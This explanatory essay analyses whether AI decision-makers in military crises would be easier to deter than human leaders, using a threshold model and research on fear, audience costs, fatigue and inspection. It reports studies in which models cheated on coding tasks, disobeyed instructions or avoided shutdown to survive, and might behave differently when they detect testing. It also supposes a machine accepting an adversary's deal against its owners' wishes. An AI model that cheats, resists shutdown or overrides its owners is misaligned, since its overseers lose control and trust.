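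Economists have long explained human deterrence without relying on fear. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) summarises Gary Becker's 1968 account, in which people obey a rule when the expected penalty exceeds the expected benefit of breaking it. Penalties can also fail to deter people who have all the usual emotions. The paper cites Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini's study of daycare centres that started fining parents who collected their children late. More parents came late, because they saw the fine as a price for extra time.

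A machine can have a w of 1 without feeling anything, as long as its score subtracts its state's losses in full. But war is harder to score than chess because there are no agreed values for what a state can gain or lose, and Payne expects the goals designers give a machine to be more ambiguous in strategy than in tactics.

Suppose the designers score a system only on territory. The state would lose 90 if punished, but only 5 of that is land, so the system's w is 5/90, or about 0.06, and its threshold is 10/15, or about 0.67. The system would look fearless to an adversary that threatened the state's cities. If the adversary instead threatened to seize land worth 90, the threshold would fall back to 0.10, but the adversary would first have to find out what the designers scored.

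Designers can largely choose what a machine treats as a loss. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) imagine a rival threatening a firm's AI agent. Unless the firm leaves a market, the rival will spend $100 on adverts attacking it. The firm could protect itself by giving its agent a "surrogate goal", which makes the agent treat the rival burning $100 as just as bad as the adverts. The rival could then threaten to burn the money instead, and carrying out that threat would not harm the firm.

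The researchers wrote 101 scenarios, each pairing an ordinary threat with an equally expensive threat to burn money, and tested whether language models responded to both the same way. Explaining surrogate goals in the prompt did not work well. Training the model further on examples worked much better, as did splitting the task into three steps. In the three-step method, the model spotted a money-burning threat, translated it into the ordinary one, and then answered the translation in a fresh context that did not mention surrogate goals.

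People don't naturally fear a rival burning its own money, but the researchers got models to react as if it were a real harm. These were cases of compellence, since the rival wanted the agent to give something up, and the agents faced them only in written scenarios. Still, they show that the prospect of harm can influence a machine's choices without any feeling behind it. A state could also design what its machine reacts to so that the machine is hard to threaten. Oesterheld and colleagues mention a blunter option, committing an agent never to give in to threats.

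Fear can still deter an attack when an accurate count of the losses would not. Suppose the real chance of punishment is 2%. A machine that counts losses accurately (w = 1) attacks, because 2% is below its threshold of 10%. A terrified leader who treats the loss as ten times worse than it is has a threshold of about 1% and holds back. If Johnson's theory of non-rational dread is right, some of the restraint of the nuclear age came from leaders like this one, and a machine that counted losses correctly would not have held back in the same way. Designers could set w to 10, but they would have to want a machine more timid than their own estimate of the losses justified.

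Scoring outcomes also has an advantage over fearing them, because a machine can give the millionth death the same weight as the first. People's concern dulls as deaths mount, an effect called psychic numbing.

### What language models inherit from frightened people

Developers don't write a score like this for a language model. They first train it to predict the next word in a large collection of text, a stage called pretraining. People wrote most of that text, and much of it is about people who are afraid, angry or desperate. Representing a character as frightened helps the model predict what the character will do after hearing a noise downstairs. Developers then train the model to play a helpful assistant, but they can't specify what the assistant should do in every situation, so the model also draws on what it learned about people.

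Payne came to a similar view of language models in a later essay, *Will machines make strategy?* (Engelsberg Ideas). He still holds that machines do not feel, but he thinks language models have absorbed some human psychology along with human language. He cites a study in which a model's judgements became more racist and ageist after researchers primed it with anxious words. This complicates his 2018 argument, because a machine with no emotions may still reproduce some of the biases that emotions cause. But the study's finding concerns prejudice, so it doesn't show that an anxious model would be more careful.

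In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic looked for emotions inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity on the stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They call the resulting pattern of activity an emotion vector.

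The vectors responded to meaning, not just emotional words. For example, when a user mentioned taking a painkiller, the vectors' activity changed with the dose. The researchers think the model learned these patterns largely in pretraining, though later training made gloomy and reflective patterns more active, and exuberant or spiteful ones less active.

They then strengthened or weakened individual vectors while the model worked on programming tasks that it could not complete honestly. Strengthening "desperate" made the model much more likely to cheat, and strengthening "calm" made it less likely.

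| Emotion vector | Cheating rate when weakened | Cheating rate when strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| Desperate | about 5% | about 70% |
| Calm | about 65% | about 10% |

States that resemble emotions change what the model does, so it isn't the emotionless calculator that the no-fear argument requires. Sofroniew and colleagues don't claim that the model feels anything.

This may not help deterrence, because a severe threat might make a language model more desperate instead of more careful, as Lebow and Stein say of human leaders under pressure. An adversary might not notice the desperation, since strengthening the "desperate" vector led the model to cheat even when its written reasoning showed no clear sign of emotion. But cheating on a programming task is very different from starting a war, and the experiment did not test whether threats make the model hold back.

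### What happens when people threaten the model itself

*Analysis of Threat-Based Manipulation in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment on how three models respond to threats, using ten kinds of professional task and six ways of framing a threat. It looks for both weaknesses that threats expose and improvements in the answers. Experiments like this can show whether threatening language changes a model's work, but giving a more thorough answer is different from refraining from an action. A test of deterrence has to offer the model something it can gain only by accepting a penalty.

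In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024), Keeling, Street and colleagues told nine language models to pick 1, 2 or 3, with each number worth that many points, and to get as many points as possible. They also told the models that picking 3 would bring momentary pain, and varied its stated intensity from 1 to 10. Each model played 50 times at each level. When the researchers left out the pain, all nine models picked 3 every time.

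| Model | Change in the odds of picking 3 for each extra point of pain | Did most answers switch away from 3 above some level of pain? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −94% | Yes |
| GPT-4o | −80% | Yes |
| Command R+ | −77% | Yes |
| GPT-4o mini | −69% | No |
| LLaMA 3.1-405b | −58% | No |
| LLaMA 3.1-8b | −10% | No |
| Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro, PaLM 2 | No relationship | No |

Picking 3 instead of 2 gained a model one point and made the pain certain. Under the model of deterrence, that was worth doing only if wC was less than 1. The three that switched must have given the pain some weight, although their instructions mentioned no goal except points. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided the pain however mild it was. If machines gave threats no weight, they would have picked 3 however severe the pain was.

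But a heavier threat sometimes had less effect, which doesn't happen in the simple model. When Keeling and colleagues described the pain in words instead of numbers, Command R+ avoided the stronger pains but went back to picking 3 when the pain was "excruciating". Claude 3 Opus refused to play 78% of the time when the pain was "extremely intense", but only 8% of the time when it was "excruciating".

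Claude 3.5 Sonnet also gave up a point to avoid strong pain, but did not give one up for pleasure of any intensity. That looks a little like the loss aversion that Payne expected machines to lack, but it could also result from training the model to be a cautious assistant.

Keeling and colleagues do not conclude that any model felt pain. A model may have picked 2 because people in its training text avoid pain. Whether a model feels pain or imitates it matters little for deterrence, as long as it behaves the same way when the stakes are real. This experiment can't show whether it would, because the prize was a single point in a game and the models date from 2024 or earlier.

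Models can also behave as if deterred when they simulate people. In *Law in Silico* (2025), researchers used the Chinese language model Qwen2.5-72B to simulate citizens who could commit theft, assault or prostitution. In several countries, simulated crime rates fell as the researchers described harsher legal consequences. In one country with a lenient attitude to prostitution, the model behaved about the same when the researchers didn't mention punishment as when they set it to zero. The model seems to have learned from human writing how much people in different societies worry about the law.

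An AI agent's role can also make it harder to deter. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a simulated society of AI agents in which one agent, called Anchor, received 54 of the 57 sanctions in one study and kept committing crimes. Its profile included an instruction to create conflict, and in its written reasoning it treated being reported as more conflict rather than as a punishment. Sanctioned agents that reoffended typically did so within about an hour of game time.

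Anchor's cost weight was effectively negative. If w is −0.05, a punishment of 90 is worth 4.5 to the attacker, and the threshold probability is 10/5.5, or about 1.8. Probabilities can't exceed 1, so even certain punishment fails to deter. An attacker indifferent to punishment would give up once it was certain.

The paper suggests that deterring AI agents may depend more on the goals people give them than on what happens to them. Anchor was one agent in one simulation, so it is weak evidence of how common such cases are, but the contrast with the Qwen citizens fits the suggestion. Both were language models facing penalties, but punishment was unwelcome in one role and a kind of success in the other. A government might be able to change a language model's attitude to punishment by rewriting a paragraph of its instructions, which it could not do with a human general.

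A machine might lack a desire for revenge as well as fear. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports on a game in which language models contributed to a group and could punish one another. The punishment a model received in one round barely correlated with the punishment it handed out in the next (correlations ranged from −0.13 to +0.12). A machine with no desire for revenge could be easier to deter than a vengeful leader, but its own threats to retaliate might be less believable.

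### Would a wish to survive help?

Some language models already behave as if they want to survive. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) placed AI agents in a simple simulated world where they needed energy to stay alive. All of the agents obeyed an instruction to fetch treasure when the route was safe. Only 33% obeyed when the route crossed deadly poison, although no one had told them to value survival. In tests, some models have also acted to avoid being shut down.

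A wish to survive could make a machine as easy to deter as Khrushchev, but only if punishing the state would also destroy the machine. Let D be how much the machine minds its own destruction. If punishment would destroy it, D adds to its loss from attacking, and the threshold becomes B / (B + wC + D). The results below use a D of 20 and the usual prize and loss.

| What the machine cares about | Threshold if holding back is safe | Threshold if holding back means being shut down |
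|---|---|---|
| Neither its state's losses nor its own survival | 1 | 1 |
| Only its own survival | 0.33 | 1 |
| Only its state's losses | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Both | 0.08 | 0.25 |

The middle column shows that a wish to survive can partly make up for indifference to the state. A machine that cares only about itself has a threshold of 0.33, much lower than 1. If the machine already counts its state's losses in full, a wish to survive adds little.

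In the last column, the machine expects its owners to shut it down if it backs off, perhaps because they would blame it for losing the crisis. It therefore also loses 20 by holding back. The machine that cares only about itself again attacks unless punishment is certain, because it expects to be destroyed either way. Even the machine that cares about both is harder to deter than one with no wish to survive.

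Copies weaken the link further. If the same system also runs on computers abroad, bombing its home country may not destroy it, so D could be close to zero. A human leader in a deep bunker might also survive the bombing, but cannot keep a copy in another country.

A wish to survive could cause trouble for the machine's owners too. The agents in the poison experiment protected themselves by disobeying. An adversary might offer to spare such a machine's data centre if it surrendered a province, and the machine might accept even if its owners would have fought.

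A state that wanted its machine to respond sensibly to threats would do better to make it give weight to the lives of the people it was supposed to protect. The adversary would also have to know that it did so. Oesterheld and colleagues make the same point about surrogate goals, which work only if the person making the threat believes the agent really cares about them.

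## What changes when there is no public to answer to and no fatigue?

In a crisis, human leaders can lose their lives, but voters can also remove them, and rivals at home can overthrow or jail them. They may also have to make their hardest decisions after several nights of bad sleep. Answering to a public can make a leader easier or harder to deter, and so can exhaustion. An AI decision-maker has no voters and does not get tired, but that doesn't necessarily make threats less effective against it.

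### How a public ties a leader's hands

A leader who threatens force in public and then backs down may suffer political damage at home, which political scientists call an audience cost. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) models a crisis as a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give up. At every moment each leader can attack, back down or escalate, and the audience cost of backing down grows as the confrontation goes on. A leader who is bluffing therefore has a reason to drop out early, and one who keeps escalating is probably willing to fight. The cost can grow so large that a leader who would have conceded at the start now prefers war. An opponent who sees this should give way, unless its own leader also now prefers war to backing down.

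In this model, visible military strength has no direct effect on who backs down once the crisis has begun, because both sides took it into account beforehand. The side with the stronger domestic audience is less likely to back down, and Fearon suggested that this side would usually be the democracy. Slantchev (2012), in *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences*, points out that the link to democracy is a guess added to the model, and that the model assumes audience costs exist and includes no reason for a public to impose them.

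In the deterrence model, an audience cost is a price of restraint, so it enters the formula just as L did for a leader who loses something by holding back. For a leader who has publicly threatened to attack and now faces a threat of retaliation, an audience cost of a makes the threshold

p* = (B + a) / (B + wC)

With the usual prize of 10, a loss of 90 and full cost weight, an audience cost of 5 raises the threshold from 0.10 to 0.15. The promise that makes a leader's threat more believable therefore also makes the leader harder to deter. If the audience cost were as large as the loss, the threshold would reach 1, and only punishment that was certain would deter the leader.

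That extreme case may be realistic. *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* (Trager 2011) compares the approval a president loses by backing down with the approval lost by fighting. Audience costs can be made so large that in some circumstances a president is sure to prefer fighting a war that will not be won to backing down. A machine whose decisions did not depend on approval would not have that reason to fight.

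### How big are audience costs?

Most of the evidence that audience costs exist comes from surveys. In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, Tomz (2007) used survey experiments to compare a leader who makes a threat and backs down with one who stays out of the dispute. People disapproved more of the leader who backed down, across a wide range of conditions. When asked why, they tended to mention the leader's inconsistency, damaged credibility and incompetence. Party loyalty doesn't seem to protect a leader. *Is There a Trump Effect*, an experiment run between Donald Trump's election in 2016 and his inauguration, found that Republicans and Democrats punished him equally for an empty threat.

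These comparisons may exaggerate a. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, argue that people punish a leader partly for inconsistency and partly for having threatened force at all. A leader who has already made the threat can't avoid the second penalty by attacking, so that penalty doesn't raise the threshold. A comparison with a leader who stayed out counts it anyway. *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019), a Duck of Minerva post by one of Nicholas Sambanis's co-authors, argues that people mainly judge whether a leader seems competent, and that earlier research overestimated audience costs by missing this.

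In principle, a public that valued consistency would also hold leaders to promises of peace, making them easier to deter. *Backing Out or Backing In* reports a survey experiment in which a president lost support for entering a conflict after promising to stay out, though less than for abandoning a threat. Other researchers repeated the experiment in 2021 for *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs* (2022) and found the penalty for abandoning a threat but not the one for breaking a promise to stay out. If the replication is right, the public presses leaders to carry out their threats but not to keep their promises of restraint.

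The historical record gives the theory much less support. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, searched crises since 1945 for leaders constrained by audience costs and found "hardly any". Leaders rarely make threats they can't back out of. They warn of unspecified consequences, and if they later want to retreat, they can say that circumstances have changed or that a minor reprisal has fulfilled the threat. Their publics care more about whether the policy was sensible than whether it matched the speech. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public that opposed using force punished its leader for failing to carry out a threat. They classify the Suez crisis of 1956, which involved the clearest ultimatum in their set, as a case in which a democratic leader backed down and the public did not punish him.

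The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached a similar conclusion in *Audience Costs* (2012), after studying great-power crises that ended without war. He argued that democratic leaders avoid committing themselves in public and that their opponents take little notice when they do. Slantchev replies that these claims are hard to reconcile, because leaders have no need to avoid public commitments unless the commitments bind them, and if they do, it is odd that opponents ignore them. Some of Trachtenberg's own cases also support the theory. In the Moroccan crisis of 1911, the German foreign secretary, Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter, stirred up nationalist feeling with his threats, and the government suffered heavy political damage at home when it accepted a settlement that Germans saw as humiliating.

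Slantchev's reply defends the logic of audience costs better than it defends the size of their effect. Leaders may avoid committing threats because the audience cost, a, would be high, but if they succeed, a is close to zero in most real crises, so a human leader who has kept a way out is no more committed than a machine.

Both sides of this debate cite the Fashoda crisis of 1898, in which Britain confronted France over the upper Nile. The British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, published his government's hard-line letters to Paris, after which he could hardly make even small concessions. Snyder and Borghard reply that the British public was already furious with France and that Salisbury was responding to it. In their view, a concession would have hurt him politically whether or not he had published anything. This matters a good deal for the theory, because only a cost created by the threat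 itself counts as an audience cost. It matters less for a comparison with AI, because existing public anger also penalizes restraint. That anger therefore belongs in the numerator of the formula with a, and a machine with no public would face neither penalty.

### What leaders lose after a lost war

The public can make leaders harder to deter, but it can also punish them for a disastrous war, which gives them a personal reason not to start one. *Accountability of politicians in international crises and the nature of audience cost* notes that the penalties for failure in a crisis range from loss of office to death. Their severity depends heavily on how a leader loses office. Only about 8% of leaders who left in a regular way, such as by losing an election, went on to suffer exile, prison or death, compared with about 80% of those who left irregularly, for instance in a coup.

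According to *War outcomes and leader tenure*, the result of a war affects how long leaders stay in power if people hold them responsible for entering it and can remove them. Both conditions hold for democratic leaders who started their wars and for some dictators. Dictators who are hard to remove tend to stay in power whether they win or lose, so in this respect they resemble an AI decision-maker, which has no office to lose.

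Suppose 30 of the usual loss of 90 is the leader's own loss of office and the other 60 falls on the country. A machine that counts the country's loss in full faces only the 60, so its threshold is 10/70, or about 0.14. The elected leader with an audience cost of 5 has a threshold of 0.15. The two are close because the machine has no audience cost pushing it to attack, but also no office to lose if it does. In this example, the leader is harder to deter than the machine if the audience cost is above about 4.3, and easier if it is below.

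The personal penalty, like a machine's wish to survive, matters most when the decision-maker cares little about the country. Suppose a ruler with no audience cost gives the country's loss of 60 only a tenth of its weight but gives full weight to the penalty of 30 for losing office. The threshold is 10/(10 + 6 + 30), or about 0.22. Without the fear of losing office, it would be 10/16, or about 0.63. Holding leaders to account therefore partly substitutes for good values, and an AI system with a badly designed score would lack that backup.

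In Debs and Goemans's model in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War*, leaders are more willing to make concessions for peace when losing office would be less bad for them and when the outcome of the dispute has less effect on whether they stay in power. This suggests that the rulers with the most to fear are not the easiest to deter. Debs and Goemans report that the model successfully predicts which types of nondemocratic regime get involved in wars.

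A ruler can lose power by conceding as well as by losing a war, like the machine that expected its owners to shut it down for backing off. Suppose a dictator would lose 50 by being overthrown, which would happen for certain after a lost war and 40% of the time after backing down. The risk of overthrow then adds 50 to C and 20 to the expected loss from backing down, which raises the threshold to 30/120, or 0.25. If the dictator could back down safely, the same fear of overthrow would lower the threshold to 10/120, or about 0.08.

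| Decision-maker, with full cost weight and a country loss of 60 | Cost of backing down | Own loss if punished | Threshold p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elected leader who has made no public threat | 0 | 30 | 0.10 |
| Machine with no office to lose | 0 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Dictator who is secure in office | 0 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Elected leader who has made a public threat | 5 | 30 | 0.15 |
| Dictator who might fall after a concession | 20 | 50 | 0.25 |

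These figures are all invented, and nobody knows how a drop in approval compares with the loss of a city. But the order of the rows depends on what would happen to the leader after each outcome, which we can often observe. Replacing an insecure dictator with a machine might make a state easier to deter, while replacing a cautious prime minister might make it harder.

An adversary can sometimes change a leader's fate by offering a safe way out. Krcmaric, a political scientist, contrasts Idi Amin of Uganda with Muammar Gaddafi of Libya. When his enemies marched on the capital in 1979, Amin fled and lived out his life comfortably in Saudi Arabia. Gaddafi, in much the same position in 2011, fought to the death even though several states had offered him sanctuary. Both men were facing defeat rather than deciding whether to attack, and the offer worked on only one of them. Still, an adversary would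 lose this tool against a machine that has no interest in its own future.

### A machine that can bluff for free

Audience costs make leaders stubborn, but they also help other governments tell which threats are real. Suppose a state is willing to fight in three crises out of ten. If empty threats carry no penalty, it will make the same threat in all ten, and an opponent should put the chance that any one threat is real at 30%. Now suppose audience costs stop the state from bluffing in five of the seven crises in which it is unwilling to fight. It then makes five threats and means three of them, so the chance that a threat is real rises to 60%. The risk of public punishment can therefore make a human leader's threats more believable, but it can't do this for an AI decision-maker with no audience.

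This only helps if opponents understand the leader's position at home, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed. John F. Kennedy's televised speech about the missiles in Cuba is a standard example of a leader raising audience costs, yet Trachtenberg found little sign that Khrushchev took American domestic politics seriously. *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (Takei, Moon and Imada, 2026) tested the same question on 1,404 Americans in October 2025. It described a country that wanted an American military base removed from its neighbour's territory. In some versions the country's leader threatened to remove the base by force, and in all of them the country did nothing in the end.

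| What Americans thought about the other country | If it was a democracy | If it was a dictatorship |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in its leader's approval at home after an empty threat | 27.1 points | 30.0 points |
| Rise in the likelihood that it would attack after a threat | 21.8 points | 23.7 points |

So the respondents expected a foreign public to punish its leader for an empty threat, and they took the threat seriously. The differences between the democracy and the dictatorship were not statistically significant. The respondents were members of the public, not leaders, and were reading a short description in which the threat was easy to see, so Khrushchev's apparent indifference may be a better guide to how governments behave. But if people expect even a dictator to suffer for making an empty threat, they may be relying on a general sense that humans hate to be humiliated, which they might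 not extend to a machine.

A state could make its machine's threats believable in other ways. In *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats*, Sterbenz and Trager (2019) distinguish signals that hurt a state only if it backs down, such as public promises, from those that require a sacrifice straight away, such as moving an army to the border. The second kind doesn't need a public. Sterbenz and Trager also argue that some threats need little proof. If a powerful state could attack a weak one with cheap drones at almost no risk, the weak state has good reason to believe the threat. Between states that could badly hurt each other, they expect signals that involve sacrifice or risk to remain necessary, including troops stationed where an attack would kill them.

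A machine could also build a reputation by carrying out its threats in earlier crises. Or it could hand the response to weapons that act automatically, since openly switching a weapon to autonomous mode can signal determination (Sacks 2023, *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*).

Designers might instead build in an artificial audience cost by subtracting points whenever the system fails to carry out a threat. If opponents could verify the penalty, they would have more reason to believe the threats. But once the system had made a threat, a penalty of 5 would also raise its threshold from 0.14 to 15/70, or about 0.21, making it stubborn like a committed politician even though it has no office to lose.

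The penalty could also make a machine more stubborn when it expected further crises. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018), which estimates a model of how crises escalate, points out that a country may accept a large audience cost today only if it expects the resulting peace to last. A machine that planned ahead might likewise refuse to back down and incur its built-in penalty if it thought its opponent would soon return with new demands.

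### Does exhaustion help to keep the peace?

Exhaustion also seems able to make leaders either more aggressive or more willing to back down. In the missile crisis, Khrushchev recalled spending a night on his office couch in his clothes, and Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, wrote in *Thirteen Days* that strain and lack of sleep were wearing down the American side. The British prime minister Anthony Eden was ill, sleeping badly and taking stimulants when he ordered the attack on Egypt in 1956. He was in no better shape about a week later, when he accepted a ceasefire under American pressure. If exhaustion helps explain the attack, it could explain the ceasefire equally well, so cases like these can't show whether it makes leaders easier or harder to deter overall.

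Laboratory studies give clearer evidence, but their results are still mixed. In a 2011 study by Vinod Venkatraman and colleagues, one night without sleep shifted volunteers from protecting themselves against losses to pursuing larger gains. In the deterrence model, that looks like a lower cost weight, which raises the threshold. But in a 2007 study by Benjamin McKenna and colleagues, sleep-deprived people took more risks than usual when they stood to gain and fewer when they stood to lose.

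Stress seems to have the opposite effect. Anthony Porcelli and Mauricio Delgado reported in 2009 that people who had just held a hand in ice-cold water gambled more to avoid losses and less to make gains. Leaders in a crisis are usually both tired and stressed, and many of them see restraint as a loss, as Sadat did in 1973. Stress would then make them more willing to attack, though lack of sleep might make them less willing. But the volunteers were gambling with small sums of money and had no advisers to stop them.

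Tired people also make more mistakes. Suppose a leader attacks only when the estimated chance of punishment is below 0.10, and the true chance is 0.15. A rested leader whose estimates are never off by more than 0.03 will always hold back. If exhaustion spreads the estimates evenly between 0.05 and 0.25, the leader will attack a quarter of the time. A machine that doesn't tire would avoid those attacks. Errors can also prevent an attack, but a state that has made a serious and clear threat is mostly worse off if its opponent is too tired to read it properly.

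Exhaustion could still help by making leaders want the crisis to end. Suppose a weary leader considers a concession as bad as eight more days of confrontation. If the leader expects the standoff to last another ten days, conceding now is the better choice. A machine that loses nothing with each extra day would rather wait. Even if it never chooses to attack, waiting is dangerous if an accident could start a war. If the chance of such an accident is 1% each day, the risk is about 10% over ten days and 26% over thirty.

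However, weariness can also make a leader want to attack to end the strain, if no acceptable deal is on offer and restraint only means more days like the last one. Ten such days would raise the usual threshold from 0.10 to 0.20. Exhaustion therefore helps to keep the peace mainly when someone has offered a tolerable settlement, as Kennedy and Khrushchev eventually did. Without one, a tireless machine may be safer than a leader who can't bear to wait any longer, although some language models behave differently in simulated crises when a deadline is close.

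Sterbenz and Trager mention that autonomous weapons can watch a target constantly without tiring. But even if a machine makes the decisions, radar crews and pilots on alert still need sleep, and keeping an army mobilised costs money. Designers could make the system count this fatigue and expense for every day a crisis lasts, which would give it a reason to accept a reasonable offer. If they didn't, two such machines could hold a standoff for months while the people carrying out their orders became more likely to make a mistake.

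## Would a calculating machine be easier to deter than a person?

Leaders often go to war on bad estimates, as Bethmann did when he discounted Britain's warnings in 1914. Deterrence theory has tended to leave such errors out. According to *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, some theories of nuclear stability assumed that a potential attacker would rationally compare costs with benefits and refrain. The best argument that AI would be easier to deter is that a machine could behave this way more consistently than people, who do so only some of the time.

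### Correcting a leader's mistakes

Payne argued much of this in the same 2018 article where he warned about machines without emotion. He imagined AI as an "oracle" that would test leaders' beliefs against huge amounts of data and discard their pet theories. He thought it would have serious shortcomings for a long time but would be free of groupthink, confirmation bias and excessive optimism. Johnson, who is more pessimistic about AI, concedes in *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* that decision-support tools might overcome groupthink and poor risk judgement, which could make crises more stable.

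An optimistic leader can attack even when they believe a threat. Suppose the prize is the usual 10, the loss is 90, and the leader correctly puts the chance of punishment at 0.30. If the leader doubles the realistic gain and halves the realistic loss, B is 20 and C is 45, so the threshold is 20/65, or about 0.31. The leader attacks because 0.30 is below that threshold. A machine that used the right figures and counted the loss in full would hold back.

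Confirmation bias means giving too little weight to evidence against what one already believes. Suppose Bethmann had started July 1914 with a 5% estimate that Britain would fight, and that each British signal was twice as likely to come from a government that meant to fight as from one that didn't. A calculator without this bias would double the odds at each signal, raising its estimate to about 10%, then 17%, then 30%. In the earlier example, Bethmann's gamble stopped making sense at about 11% or 22%, depending on how bad he thought restraint would be, so two or three signals would have been enough to deter the calculator. But if a government that meant to stay out would have been just as likely to send those signals, the estimate should have stayed at 5%, however well the machine reasoned.

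The gain from avoiding groupthink depends on independent opinions. If five advisers each judge a threat correctly 70% of the time and make up their own minds, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. If four of them repeat whatever the first one thinks, the figure falls to 70%. Running an AI system five times may not produce five independent advisers, because all five copies were trained on the same data and could easily make the same mistake.

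Payne also pointed out that wounded prestige drives a good deal of human strategy, and that a machine indifferent to prestige might not respond to a provocation, which would make it easier to deter. But he saw a drawback, because the people the machine served might care very much about the insult.

Payne saw no reason in principle to expect machines to be safer, because human mental shortcuts often work well and it was unclear what would shape a machine's choices in their place. Language models may also have brought back some of the human biases, since Payne found optimism in a model he tested in 2026.

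### How much is accuracy worth?

The value of an accurate machine depends on how heavily it weighs losses and on the leader it replaces. All four decision-makers below stand to gain 10 or lose 90.

| Decision-maker | Cost weight w | Choice when the true chance of punishment is 0.30 | True chance needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic leader, who sees a sixth of the true chance | 1 | Sees 0.05 and attacks | 0.60 |
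| Accurate machine that counts a tenth of the loss | 0.1 | Sees 0.30 and attacks | 0.53 |
| Accurate machine that counts the whole loss | 1 | Sees 0.30 and holds back | 0.10 |
| Nervous leader, who sees twice the true chance | 1 | Sees 0.60 and holds back | 0.05 |

Replacing the optimist with a machine that counts the whole loss lowers the chance needed for deterrence from 0.60 to 0.10. A machine that counts only a tenth of the loss is barely easier to deter than the optimist.

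Optimistic leaders probably start more than their share of crises, since nervous leaders tend to stay out of them. Historians can therefore find plenty of wars that a calculating machine would have avoided, though they will have trouble finding attacks that a machine would have made but nervous leaders did not.

### Why good calculators can still fight

Two sides in a dispute could still go to war even if both had machines that made no errors and counted every loss in full. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational states ever fight, given that war is costly and they could usually find a settlement that both would prefer.

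Suppose a challenger and a defender dispute territory worth 100. The challenger has a 60% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. War is therefore worth 50 to the challenger and 30 to the defender, and any deal that gives the challenger between 50 and 70 is better for both than war.

One reason they might miss that deal is private information. Each side knows more than the other about its own strength and determination, and has a reason to exaggerate them. Suppose the challenger's losses from fighting are either 5 or 30, so that war is worth 55 to a determined challenger and 30 to a reluctant one. The defender can't tell which it faces, but thinks there is a 30% chance that the challenger is determined.

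| The defender's offer | Reluctant challenger | Determined challenger | Average result for the defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | Accepts, and the defender keeps 45 | Accepts, and the defender keeps 45 | 45 |
| 30 | Accepts, and the defender keeps 70 | Fights, and the defender gets 30 | 58 |

The defender does better on average by offering 30 and accepting a 30% chance of war. Better arithmetic wouldn't change that choice. The challenger can't solve the problem by announcing its determination, because a reluctant challenger would make the same announcement to get 55.

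Military AI could make this kind of war more likely. Payne expected that small differences in the quality of AI would have large effects on the battlefield, and that states would be unsure whose AI was better before a war began. He thought this could encourage brinkmanship and miscalculation.

### Could an opponent inspect the machine?

An AI decision-maker might also reduce the problem of private information, because engineers can read its rule or score and run it through test crises, and they could let the other side do the same. No human leader can be examined this way, so nobody could check how much Bethmann would give up to avoid a war with Britain. If the defender could confirm that the challenger's machine was determined, the two could agree on a share between 55 and 70, and private information would no longer give them a reason to fight. Inspection could also reassure a state, for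 instance by showing that a neighbour's machine gains no points for taking land.

How much an inspector could learn depends on the design.

| What the inspector wants to know | Fixed rule | Trained system |
|---|---|---|
| What the designers asked for | Read the rule | Read the score or the written instructions |
| What it does in a particular crisis | Work it out from the rule | Run that crisis many times |
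| What it would do in a crisis unlike any test | Work it out from the rule | No reliable method |
| Whether it is the system actually in command | Check the command computers | Check the command computers |

A trained system's score shows what its designers rewarded, which may differ from what the system learned to value. Suppose the score counts both land and cities in full, but in every simulated war the cities fell only when the surrounding land did. A system that learned to protect land and ignore cities would have scored just as well. An inspector who read the score would conclude that the system gave cities full weight (w = 1), and the mistake might go unnoticed until an adversary threatened to bomb a city without invading.

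Testing can help predict what a machine will do, within limits. If it attacks in none of 3,000 test crises, an inspector can be 95% confident that it attacks in fewer than about one in a thousand crises drawn from the same pool. A real crisis may not resemble that pool, especially if an adversary is trying to confuse the machine. In an interview with the Carnegie Council (2021), Payne mentioned a picture of a turtle that researchers had altered so that an image-recognition system confidently labelled it a rifle. A more capable system might recognise that it was being tested and behave differently. Reading its written reasoning wouldn't reliably show how it would behave either, since Anthropic's experiment with emotion vectors produced cheating with no clear sign of emotion in the text.

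An inspector also has to know that the machine being tested is the one in command. Part of this is easy, because a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file, will almost certainly change if anyone alters a single number in the system. But the inspector can take fingerprints only on computers that the owner makes available. Payne said in the interview that a state is only "one upload away" from making a human-controlled system autonomous, and that outsiders would find it very hard to know. A state could replace a cautious machine with a bold one just as easily.

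Governments would have their own reasons to refuse inspection, including the fear that a rival who learned the machine's threshold would exploit it. Johnson notes that a rival who can't verify an AI system may overestimate it, which strengthens deterrence, or underestimate it, which weakens deterrence. The owner may therefore prefer to leave the rival uncertain.

*Algorithmic Stability*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, provides some experimental evidence on whether this uncertainty matters. In early 2023, CSIS ran crisis games with players who had at least ten years of national security experience. Varying what players knew about a rival's use of AI had no observable effect on strategy, but gaps in knowledge about the rival's algorithms did raise the risk of escalation once fighting had begun. Inspection might therefore do more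 to contain a war than to prevent one, although the players were reacting to an imagined rival's AI in general and had no actual machine to examine.

### Promises that owners can rewrite

Even a perfect inspection shows only what a machine is like today. Fearon's other main explanation for war is that states can't always commit to keeping a bargain, even when they know everything about each other.

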